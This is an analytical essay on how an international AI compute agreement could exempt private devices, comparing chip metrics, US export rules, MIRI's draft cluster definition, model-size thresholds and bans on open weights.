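The H20's advantage disappears with large batches. For the 30-billion-weight model at 16 bits from the earlier example, the H20's arithmetic units would limit it to about 2,500 tokens per second, which it would reach with 37 simultaneous requests. The H100 would overtake it at around 44 requests, and with 300 it would produce nearly seven times as much text. The H20 would also take 0.4 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt, compared with 0.06 seconds for the H100. These estimates leave out the time each chip spends reading its records of the conversations. That time depends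 on bandwidth, so long conversations would extend the H20's advantage to larger batches.

An exemption based only on TPP would therefore seriously misclassify some devices. A threshold of 2,400 would exempt the H20 but not the RTX 5090, although the H20 can generate text for a single user more than twice as fast and has three times the memory. Specialized chips could widen the gap between TPP and inference performance. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that today's graphics chips have far more arithmetic capacity than text generation needs and too little memory to hold a modern model. *RPU* (2026) describes a chip designed around memory bandwidth. In simulations with a 405-billion-weight model, it responded up to 45 times faster than an H100 system that used the same power, and produced up to 18.6 times as much text. No one has measured these gains on a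 finished chip, but they suggest that makers could increase inference capacity through memory bandwidth, which an arithmetic threshold doesn't measure.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a license to export to China the H20 or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Chinese companies had by then ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, or some 1.3 million chips by IFP's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reports that the government also restricted AMD's MI308. NVIDIA eventually took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

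This restriction used a product, not a published number, to set its limit. That made it quick to impose, but competitors could also infer that they had to stay just under 4,000 gigabytes per second. The restriction did not last long enough to show whether they would design chips to that limit. In late July, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration signaled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China.

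IFP had proposed two permanent replacements. One was to control any data-center chip packaged with the kinds of HBM that already needed a license when sold separately. At the time, that memory didn't need a license if it was attached to a processor. The other was to make memory bandwidth a control parameter, which IFP considered more flexible because officials could easily change the number. For an exemption, bandwidth has a further advantage over a test for HBM because it also counts the fast memory in a gaming card, in proportion to its speed.

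### The January 2026 rule

The next US rule did use bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM is one type of it. Officials review applications to export these chips from the United States to China or Macau case by case if exporters meet further conditions. For chips at or above either limit, they apply a presumption of denial. The rule therefore loosened the controls and allows exports of chips well above the H20.

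A chip qualifies only if it is below both limits, so a maker cannot offset a higher value on one with a lower value on the other. An exemption should also require a device to be below both limits, but they would have to be much lower, because the rule's limits would exempt the H200. The rule's limits also appear to be based on existing products. The rule names the H200 and MI325X as examples, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a supplier's blog post, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is 1 percent below the limit, and its bandwidth is 8 percent below.

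Two of the conditions make it difficult to design a new chip to fit the limit. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. It also caps the total TPP of a product sent to China at half the total that US customers have received of that product. A chip made only for China would have no US sales, so its quota would be zero. An exemption could similarly exclude, at least initially, new models with unusually high bandwidth for their arithmetic performance. Permanently limiting the exemption to existing models would be impractical for phones and computers, because makers replace them every year.

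The rule's definition of memory bandwidth covers both HBM and GDDR (the memory in gaming cards), wherever the memory is located. But it excludes memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect, as long as the maker reports that speed as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule doesn't limit. In a case-by-case review, an official can notice a suspicious figure and refuse the license. Nobody would check the figures under an automatic exemption, so its text should limit the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth.

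Some chips hold data in SRAM, a very fast memory inside the processor, and would have little or no DRAM bandwidth to report. Qualcomm (2026) promotes another approach, high bandwidth compute, which places the arithmetic units beside the stored data so that less data has to travel and the connection can be slower. A device of this kind could have a modest rated bandwidth and still generate text quickly. Qualcomm has a commercial interest in promoting the design, but the problem for regulators does not depend on how well its product performs. A better definition would measure the rate at which the arithmetic units can read stored weights from any kind of memory.

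Laboratories could check this by timing a standard open-weight model on the device. If a model with 10 gigabytes of active parameters produces 50 tokens per second for one user, the device must be reading at least 500 gigabytes per second. The test must rule out methods that produce several tokens each time the device reads the parameters. The result would depend partly on the software, and a maker might ship slow software for the test and improve it later. Laboratories should therefore treat the timed speed as a minimum and calculate a maximum from the hardware.

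The January rule already requires a laboratory based in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, to review every shipment before export. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing. It confirms the TPP, both kinds of bandwidth and the amount of memory packaged with the processor. An international agreement would need laboratories in more than one country, since China would be unlikely to accept only American ones, but both sides could easily buy retail devices to test.

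The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calls the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Its objections include that exporters could not credibly promise to leave US supply unaffected, and that after a sale, buyers can pass chips on and forbidden users can reach them through the cloud. But it treats the laboratory test as a real check on technical specifications. That difference favors basing an exemption on performance, which inspectors can verify before a device reaches its owner, although a performance limit would not stop the owner from buying a hundred exempt devices.

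### Memory capacity and MIRI's amendment

Memory determines which models a device can hold, and it is the easiest of these qualities to check. Memory chips carry part numbers, and ordinary software reports the total. A maker could sell a device with little memory and leave room to add more, so a test should count the largest amount the device can accept.

Since 2026, MIRI's draft agreement has used memory as well as computing capacity to decide which installations count as a covered chip cluster. The original definition covered any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives that capacity as 15,840 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 253,440, which rounds each H100 up to 990 trillion. The amended definition also covers any cluster with more accelerator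 memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes.

The reason for the amendment was the A100. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third as many as the H100, but its larger version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Fifty A100s amount to 15.76 H100-equivalents, just under the old threshold, and have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices an A100 at $7,000 and an H100 at $25,000, so 50 A100s would cost $350,000 and 16 H100s would cost $400,000, before the servers. Other chips had a similar advantage. Forty-nine of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips stayed under the threshold with 3,136 gigabytes, and 16 of NVIDIA's GH200s did so with 2,304. Under the amended definition, the rules cover any cluster with more than 16 A100s.

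According to MIRI's blog post, the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models on unregistered hardware, but MIRI's paper puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 operations. Both estimate that the training would need about five times as many sites, which would be harder to hide. The blog post's figure may refer to larger models, but the post does not specify a size, so the paper's estimate is safer to quote. In one place, the paper mistakenly gives the registration threshold as 4,000 gigabytes, and a drafter who copied that figure would bring back most of the gap.

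These estimates come from simulated training runs, and the effect on model size does not apply to inference. Rahman finds that the memory limit reduces the largest model that one unregistered site can train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. Training at that limit takes about 14 bytes per weight, because the chips must store much more than the weights. Inference can use as little as half a byte per weight. The same 1,280 gigabytes could therefore hold a model with more than two trillion weights, so an unregistered site could still run the best open-weight models.

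The amendment does reduce the amount of text that such a site can generate. Each A100 reads its memory at about 2,040 gigabytes per second. Fifty of them reach about 102,000, nearly twice the 53,600 of 16 H100s, while the 16 that remain exempt reach about 33,000. The limit also leaves less memory for records of conversations, so the site can serve fewer users at once. A memory limit on A100s therefore partly limits bandwidth too, because bandwidth and capacity come in a fairly fixed proportion on this chip, which is not true of consumer devices.

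### Counting gaming cards and large-memory desktops

RTX 5090 graphics cards installed in one room count as a single cluster. Each card performs 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit sums, so 75 cards stay below the limit of 15,840 trillion and 76 exceed it. Each card also has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 40 cards reach the 1,280-gigabyte limit without exceeding it, and 41 exceed it.

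The result changes if inspectors use the TPP figure in the same definition. By the US method of counting, each card has a TPP of 6,704, so 38 cards together exceed the threshold of 253,440. The two measures of capacity are equivalent for an H100 but differ by a factor of two for this card. An owner with 60 cards could claim to be below the threshold by one measure, while an inspector could use the other to place them above it. The definition should use a single measure and specify how to calculate it.

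It is unclear whether the memory test applies to gaming cards. The amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which would naturally include the GDDR on a graphics card. But the blog post introducing the definition refers to high-bandwidth memory, and Rahman writes that farms of graphics cards for rendering films fall below the threshold because they use GDDR. If the test excludes GDDR, only the limit on operations would apply to gaming cards, and 75 of them could stay unregistered. Together they would read their memory at about 134,000 gigabytes per second, two and a half times the rate of 16 H100s.

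The wording matters even more for large-memory desktops. In a DGX Spark, the processor and the AI chip share 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, a type of memory common in phones and laptops. If "accelerator memory" includes shared memory, eleven of these machines would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte threshold. Together they would have about 1.4 H100-equivalents of processing performance and less memory bandwidth than a single H100, so a small laboratory would have to register equipment that generates text quite slowly. Laptops could raise the same problem, since forty-one MacBook Pros with 32 gigabytes each would also exceed the threshold unless the agreement's definition of an AI chip excluded them.

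If only HBM counts, the memory test never applies to the DGX Spark. An owner could keep 126 of them, with more than 16,000 gigabytes of memory, before the limit on operations took effect. The larger DGX Station has about 288 gigabytes of HBM and 496 of LPDDR. An owner would exceed the memory limit with a second DGX Station if all memory counts, and with a fifth if only HBM does.

The next table shows which unit would bring a cluster under the rules by each method. The last column uses the combined memory bandwidth of 16 H100s as the threshold, a hypothetical test that MIRI has not proposed.

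| Device | 16-bit operations | All accelerator and shared memory | HBM only | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17th | 17th | 17th | 17th |
| A100 (80 GB) | 51st | 17th | 17th | 27th |
| RTX 5090 | 76th | 41st | never | 30th |
| DGX Spark | 127th | 11th | never | 197th |
| DGX Station | 7th | 2nd | 5th | 7th or 8th |

Of the four columns, bandwidth is the most sensible basis for a limit on inference. It covers gaming cards in smaller numbers than either memory test does, because the cards generate text quickly for their price. Forty RTX 5090s, the most that the broad memory test allows, would cost about $200,000 at $5,000 each and have a third more bandwidth than 16 H100s. The bandwidth test also exempts desktops with low bandwidth, however much memory they have. It would have to accompany a limit on operations, because bandwidth alone would understate the capacity of devices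 that serve large batches.

### Combining the measures

There is some evidence that processing performance combined with limits on a chip's architecture predicts inference performance better than processing performance alone. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, modeled many chip designs that would comply with the US rules. The best of them processed prompts 4 percent faster than a restricted chip and generated text 27 percent faster. When they added architectural limits, the range of actual performance among chips with the same processing rating became up to 42 times narrower. They also argue that regulators could define a gaming chip by architectural features that inherently limit its AI performance, instead of by how the maker advertises it. The results come from models of chips, and the 42-fold figure is the best case.

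Additional performance measures make a rule harder to follow. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 controls, and that many firms would either not know whether they were complying or restrict legitimate trade to be safe. The agency disagreed but simplified the calculations. Owners of exempt devices would have even less expertise than exporters and should not have to calculate anything, so the maker or a laboratory would need to give each device model a single rating.

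One workable rating would be the larger of two ratios, the device's TPP to the H100's and its memory bandwidth to the H100's. The DGX Spark would then count as 0.13 of an H100, the RTX 5090 as 0.53, the A100 as 0.61 and the H20 as 1.19. A maker could not lower a device's rating by cutting only the smaller ratio, and owners could add up the ratings of several devices. A per-device limit set between the RTX 5090 and the A100 would separate a gaming card from a data-center chip today, but the gap is narrow, and the next generation of gaming cards would probably exceed the limit.

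This rating leaves out memory capacity, which has more effect on what models a device can run than on how fast it runs them. If the limit is meant to keep particular models off exempt devices, and not only to restrict how much text people can generate, rating devices by bandwidth and operations is not enough.

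## Setting the exemption by the size of the model

An exemption could depend on the model instead of the device. People could run small models on any hardware, and the limit would apply only to large ones. Such a rule would address which models a device can hold, which the combined device rating leaves out. But "small" can refer to at least four properties of a model, and people other than the developer can change three of them after the weights are public.

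### Four ways to measure a model

A drafter could measure a model's size by its total parameters (all of its weights), its active parameters (the weights it uses for each token), the bytes it takes up in memory, or the number of operations used to train it. Total and active parameters are the same in a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. They differ widely in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router picks a few of many separate blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. In Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, so the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

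The two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 show how much the tests' results can differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives their parameter counts and the amount of text they were trained on, 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The other figures below are estimates. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to calculate how to correct it.

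| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Memory at 16 bits per weight | 568 GB | 3,200 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits per weight | 142 GB | 800 GB |
| Memory at 2.5 bits per weight | 89 GB | 500 GB |
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10^24 operations | 9.7 × 10^24 operations |

Gemma 4 31B, the dense model that runs on a gaming card, has about a ninth of V4-Flash's total parameters but more than twice its active parameters. An exemption for models with up to 20 billion active parameters would cover V4-Flash and exclude Gemma, while one for models with up to 100 billion total parameters would do the reverse. A limit of 100 GB would cover V4-Flash only if someone had compressed it below the 4 bits at which DeepSeek publishes most of the model's weights. MIRI's draft would ban training that uses more than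 10^24 operations. If the exemption used the same limit, V4-Flash would exceed it by a factor of two and a half.

The four tests measure different things. The number of active parameters is a better indicator of a model's speed than of its ability. Total parameters are more closely related to how much knowledge a model stores. DeepSeek, for example, reports that V4-Flash does worse than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge because it is smaller. Size in bytes determines which devices can hold the model. Training compute tracks general capability most closely of the four, but only loosely.

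### How compression and editing change the result

Storing the weights in fewer bits reduces the number of bytes but not the other three measures. The French developer Mistral offers its 675-billion-parameter Large 3 model in two versions. The 8-bit version needs a server with B200 or H200 chips, while the 4-bit version runs on a server with H100s or A100s.

Compression below 4 bits reduces accuracy more, but a careful method can keep the loss moderate. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reduced Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, from 96.8 GB to 17.7 GB by storing its experts at an average of 2.75 bits per weight. Its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 72.7 to 70.0, and at 2 bits it fell to 62.6. The 2.75-bit version lost more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score fell from 67.9 to 61.6. A 20 GB limit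 would therefore have exempted a model that kept most of its ability but was originally almost five times the limit.

Mixture-of-experts models shrink considerably when their experts are stored at fewer bits per weight, because the experts make up nearly all of the file. According to *ProQuant* (2026), they account for 64.4 of the 69.3 GB that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B occupies at 16 bits. At 2 bits, the same experts would take up about 8 GB.

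Compression can also bring a model under a limit on hardware. At 4 bits, V4-Flash is slightly too big for the 128 GB of memory in a DGX Spark desktop. At 2.5 bits it would fit, and the desktop's memory bandwidth would allow up to 67 tokens per second. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 GB at 4 bits, more than the 1,280 GB that MIRI's amended draft would allow an unregistered site. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed copy that someone other than Moonshot has put online, should need roughly 900 GB.

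People can also reduce the parameter counts. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, another such upload, has 288 experts in each layer, merged from the 384 in an earlier Moonshot model. This should reduce the total from 1.1 trillion parameters to little more than 800 billion, but the upload's description still lists about a trillion, so a regulator could not rely on it. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) discusses lowering the number of active parameters by having the router choose half as many experts, without retraining.

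Training compute is the only one of the four measures that nobody can lower after the model is trained. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that it is objective, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that regulators can verify it later. But regulators need the developer's records to verify it. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) gives V4's total and active parameters but not its training compute, so the estimates above depend on token counts that the company chose to publish elsewhere. The law journal article also notes that there is no agreed standard for what to include. Most estimates count only the final run of the main training stage, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The article recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. An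 exemption cannot work that way on private devices, because nobody would be there to carry out the scrutiny.

### Why size drifts away from capability

A size limit would go out of date even if size were measured accurately, because developers keep getting more ability out of models of a given size. One method is distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its far larger R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead gave the same starting model extensive reinforcement learning, without R1's outputs, it scored 47 percent. The two versions have the same number of weights and take up the same memory.

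The training compute hardly shows the difference either. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, well below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft would require approval. A single server with eight H100s could finish in under a week at 40 percent of its rated speed. A rule that counted all the computation behind a model, including the original training, would put the distilled model above the threshold if its starting model was above it. But it would still treat the distilled model and the much weaker starting model almost alike.

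Algorithmic progress has a similar effect. Compared before the final training stages, V4-Flash outperforms its predecessor V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, so V4-Flash does better with about two fifths as many. Some of the gain came from training V4-Flash on more than twice as much text, but it still needed less training compute than V3, the model from which V3.2 descends. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The law journal article cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a threshold fixed for three years would end up admitting models as capable as those that needed sixteen times the threshold when it was set.

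A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning for longer. DeepSeek found that, with more tokens for thinking, V4-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks and matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading closed models of late 2025. It still trails V4-Pro on knowledge and on the harder tasks for AI agents. Longer reasoning takes time, but the owner of an exempt device may have plenty. On the DGX Spark, 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 25 minutes. A limit on how much text a device can generate would account for this, but a test of model size would not.

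A good reply to all this is that the companies with the largest models can use the same methods, so the frontier moves too and small models stay behind. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models. Models that fit on a gaming card are probably further behind. If a treaty's purpose is to stop one country from gaining a decisive lead over another, a small model that is always a year behind may not threaten that purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the delay also gives defenders time to prepare.

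The reply is weaker for dangers that don't depend on how small models compare with the largest ones. The open-weight model that wrote working attacks on Firefox could do so regardless of how much better the closed models were. Defenders with stronger models can repair a browser, but they cannot so easily protect a population from a new pathogen. The reply also assumes that the largest models can keep improving. An agreement that held them back while researchers went on improving small ones would shrink the gap, perhaps to nothing. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, thinks that someone will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another answered that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case limits on data centers would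 slow the improvement of small models too. If that forum estimate is about right, a size threshold might last for years under an agreement, but if it is far too high, no fixed threshold is safe.

### Checking which model a private device runs

Even if the drafters agreed on a size limit, compliance would be harder to check on a home computer than in a data center. An inspector in a data center could ask to see the model and its records, but the owner of a home computer can rename, encrypt or delete the model file.

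Software could look for known model files as an antivirus program looks for viruses, by comparing each file with a list of digital fingerprints. But compressing a model or fine-tuning it, even slightly, changes the fingerprint, and the uploads described above show that hobbyists do this routinely. Microsoft (2026), in a letter defending open-weight models, accepts that modified versions are hard to trace. The scanner would also have to search everyone's files, which is the kind of intrusion the exemption is supposed to avoid.

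Special hardware might do better in principle. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that lets others verify what the chip has done or will do. An international body would oversee production and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If it tested one in a thousand, it would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But Aarne and Petrie intend this for the most powerful chips. They think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt, and they expect people could still get small amounts of computing power outside the system. They also warn that a single compromised device may be enough to leak a powerful model. Extending the scheme to phones and laptops would mean replacing billions of devices, and each new one would be a possible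 source of leaks.

The remaining option is to limit the device's memory. A card with 32 GB can hold at most about 100 billion weights at 2.5 bits each, whatever the owner does, and can run larger models only slowly. This is the only size limit that works on private hardware without anyone inspecting the files, but it restricts devices rather than models. It also has to allow for the strongest compression people might use, not just the format in which the developer released the model.

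### Controlling the supply of weights

The alternative is to control which models reach exempt devices. Few organizations can train a leading model, and they need data centers that inspectors can find. Plan A takes this approach by banning new open-weight models starting in 2030, which would leave exempt devices with older or privately trained models.

Plan A would make companies publish their research, including their training code, instead of their models' weights. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* gives as the main reason that training a finished model out of refusing harmful requests takes far less computing power than building an equally capable model from published code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, also notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights after release, though it favors a middle course between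 open and closed models. *Our response* also argues that publishing research is better for people who want to check an AI for hidden aims, because code and training data are easier to audit than the billions of numbers in a model's weights.

Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, considers the ban a real loss of freedom but suspects that the loss may turn out to be small. The newest open-weight models of 2026 cost more than $100 million to train. If a leading model costs $10 billion by 2030, companies may stop giving such models away even without a law. Because the research would be public, any company with enough computing power could build a comparable system. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's capacity. Alexander is less confident of this, because a government could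 adopt the ban without the requirement to publish.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that it is misleading to call the plan open when it bans open weights, and that forced publication would weaken the incentive to invent. The authors agree that it would weaken this incentive and welcome the effect, because they want algorithms to improve more slowly. In the discussion below their response, one commenter disputes that code is easier to audit than weights, arguing that researchers have more tools for examining weights. An author then concedes that most of the training data would not be public, so outsiders could not fully audit it without AI.

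Microsoft objects on security grounds that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that a world relying on a few closed models has a few points of failure. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, adds in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that these models give people more control over the technology they depend on. The most serious objection for an exemption comes from *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critical review of Plan A, which points out that without new open weights, all advanced inference would take place on computers that governments monitor. People could keep their devices but would gradually lose the private use of AI that made the exemption worth having. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is more sympathetic to the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions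 to Plan A*, quotes him as uneasy about the wider campaign against open models but pleased that this plan is friendlier to openness than others.

Publishing algorithms also undermines the purpose of withholding weights. Owners of exempt servers could apply new methods of compression, distillation and reasoning to the models they already have, and a ban aimed at large companies would not stop someone from fine-tuning a model on one machine for a week. To address this, Plan A proposes banning the most dangerous kinds of research and slowing the rest. The plan does not depend on the ban, so a drafter could adopt one without the other.

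The ban would not affect weights that people had already downloaded. A copy of V4-Flash fits on an inexpensive portable drive, and DeepSeek's license lets anyone keep it, modify it and pass it on. How capable the downloaded models are depends on when the ban begins. In 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Those two models had alarmed both the US government and Anthropic because of what they could do for hackers. If that forecast is right, a ban that starts in 2030 will come at least two years after models of that strength have spread to private drives, and it could only prevent later models from spreading the same way.

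## Setting the exemption by type of device or place of use

An exemption can also depend on what a device is for or where it is used. A drafter could exempt phones, cars and robots by name, or every chip outside a data center, without measuring performance or finding out which models people run. Owners could easily follow such a rule, since most people know whether they have bought a car or a server. But a chip's intended purpose does not physically restrict what it can run, and a robot's computer can run a language model as easily as a desktop can.

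Most experience with such rules comes from US export controls, which treat data-center chips more strictly than other chips with the same performance.

### The data-center test in US export rules

Entry 3A090 of the US control list combines a device-class exemption with a performance threshold. The entry contains the limits on TPP and performance density, but a note in the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025 excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more stay under control whatever their purpose, but sellers of those that are not for data centers can use a license exception instead of applying for a license.

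| | TPP below 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed or marketed for data centers | no control | license exception available |
| Designed or marketed for data centers | no control, license exception or full license, depending on TPP and density | full license |

Marketing can determine which controls apply to a chip. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 gaming card has a TPP of about 3,600 and a performance density of about 9.5, and it needs no license. If NVIDIA marketed the same chip for data centers, the strictest controls would apply, because its density is above 5.92.

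A chip passes the test only if its maker neither designed it for data centers nor markets it for them. A chip designed for data centers therefore fails even if the company advertises it to gamers. An international text should say "neither designed nor marketed", because a lawyer could argue that a chip meets "not designed or marketed" by satisfying only one of the two conditions.

The exception for China and other countries under a US arms embargo is called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). An exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security at least 25 days before shipping, which gives officials time to demand a license application instead. In November 2024, according to the bureau's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the notice had to state the chip's TPP and density and include a data sheet or other evidence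 of how the maker designs and markets it. By December 2025 the bureau also required the memory bandwidth, a list of the buyer's approvals over the past 12 months, and a statement of whether the chips would go into a computing cluster. If so, the exporter had to give the cluster's total TPP and say whether outside customers would use it. The additions suggest that officials could not learn enough from a data sheet.

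This procedure is practical only for large orders. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows only one end user per notice and does not let a distributor be a party to the notice. A gaming card that passes through a wholesaler and a shop has no known end user when it crosses the border. An exemption for billions of devices would have to work without such notices.

Chip factories cannot rely on how a chip is marketed. The agency presumes that any advanced chip they export exceeds the limits and is meant for data centers. A factory can overcome the presumption with a performance statement from a chip designer that the agency has approved or authorized, or by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. An assurance from the customer is not enough.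 Both kinds of accepted evidence are technical, presumably because a factory has the design file but cannot know how the customer will advertise the chip.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a test based on where chips end up. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding export limits by renting chips in third countries. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 758 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, and the license requirement also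 applies when someone changes a chip's use after export.

The law firm lists no changes to the marketing test, although the new rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had amended the NAC exception, so anyone copying the questions about clusters would need to check which are still in force.

The new test applies to some gaming cards. The RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,704, is on the control list even though it is marketed for gaming, so a data center that used 1,790 of them to serve Chinese companies would exceed the threshold. The RTX 5080 is not on the list, so a data center could install any number of them, and four RTX 5080s together have more memory bandwidth than an H100. A place-of-use test can cover only the devices on its list, and the marketing test has removed some that are useful for inference.

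### Grunewald's study of gaming cards

In 2024 Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated how much China could gain by stockpiling gaming cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* simulates three scenarios through 2035. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. In the "massive investment" scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. Grunewald considers this implausible because the United States would react, so it serves as an upper bound. In the "improved enforcement" scenario, they can import fewer cards legally and have to smuggle some.

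Grunewald concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number by a factor of about three. The stockpile would probably provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. It would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model on the scale Grunewald then expected of GPT-5, but not to keep up with frontier models.

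The best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips in 2024 and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. Grunewald expected data-center chips to be about three times faster than gaming cards at training large models in 2025 and five times faster in 2035.

In inference, the speed gap depends on batch size, so those ratios do not apply directly. A million RTX 5090s would have as much memory bandwidth as 535,000 H100s, and could use it efficiently if each copy of the model fitted on one card.

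Prices have also changed since the study. At $5,000 for an RTX 5090 and $25,000 for an H100, the two now provide about the same arithmetic per dollar if both add up their results at 32-bit precision, but the RTX 5090 still provides 2.7 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. Gaming cards have therefore lost most of their price advantage for training but kept much of it for generating text in small batches.

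Grunewald advised the US government to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips for now. Chip designers can adapt to almost any precise technical definition, and Grunewald knew of none that was good enough. Grunewald advised the government to keep looking for one, and meanwhile to deny the license exception to blacklisted companies and to any future gaming card that is very suitable for large AI workloads. Excluding such cards would make the exemption a case-by-case decision for the most powerful ones. A national agency can make those decisions for exports from a handful of companies, but treaty members would have to agree on each card or delegate the decision to a technical body.

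An international limit would also create a stronger incentive to stockpile gaming cards than those Grunewald studied. Grunewald thought China would have little reason to use gaming cards if it could make enough AI chips of its own. Under a treaty, Chinese data-center chips would also count toward the limit, so exempt cards would be attractive however many chips China made. NVIDIA has limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and Grunewald points out that chipmakers generally want AI companies to buy the more expensive data-center products. But if a treaty restricted sales of those products, NVIDIA could earn more by making its exempt cards better at AI.

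### Rebuilt cards and NVIDIA's driver license

Grunewald cites news reports that Chinese workshops were already rebuilding gaming cards for AI by fitting larger memory chips or changing the cards' shape to suit data centers. More memory makes a card much more useful for inference. Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits per weight takes up about 31 GB, so it does not fit on a 24 GB card but would fit if the card's memory were doubled.

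NVIDIA does not design or market these rebuilt cards for data centers, so a test based only on the original maker's design and marketing would still treat them as consumer products. The exemption should lapse when anyone modifies a device for data-center use or increases its memory beyond what the maker offers. An inspector could identify a rebuilt card by opening it and checking the part numbers on its memory chips, which would not match the maker's parts list.

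NVIDIA's own license for its driver, the software that a computer needs to operate the card, forbids the use of consumer cards in data centers. NVIDIA can enforce this contract with the user only if it finds out where the card is. IAPS recommends that chipmakers also void the warranty and refuse support when they suspect such use. These penalties would inconvenience a company that depends on NVIDIA's help, but they would hardly affect a workshop that has already replaced the card's memory, since it has probably given up the warranty. Grunewald thought that a substantial engineering effort could overcome the problems with drivers, support and the shape of the cards.

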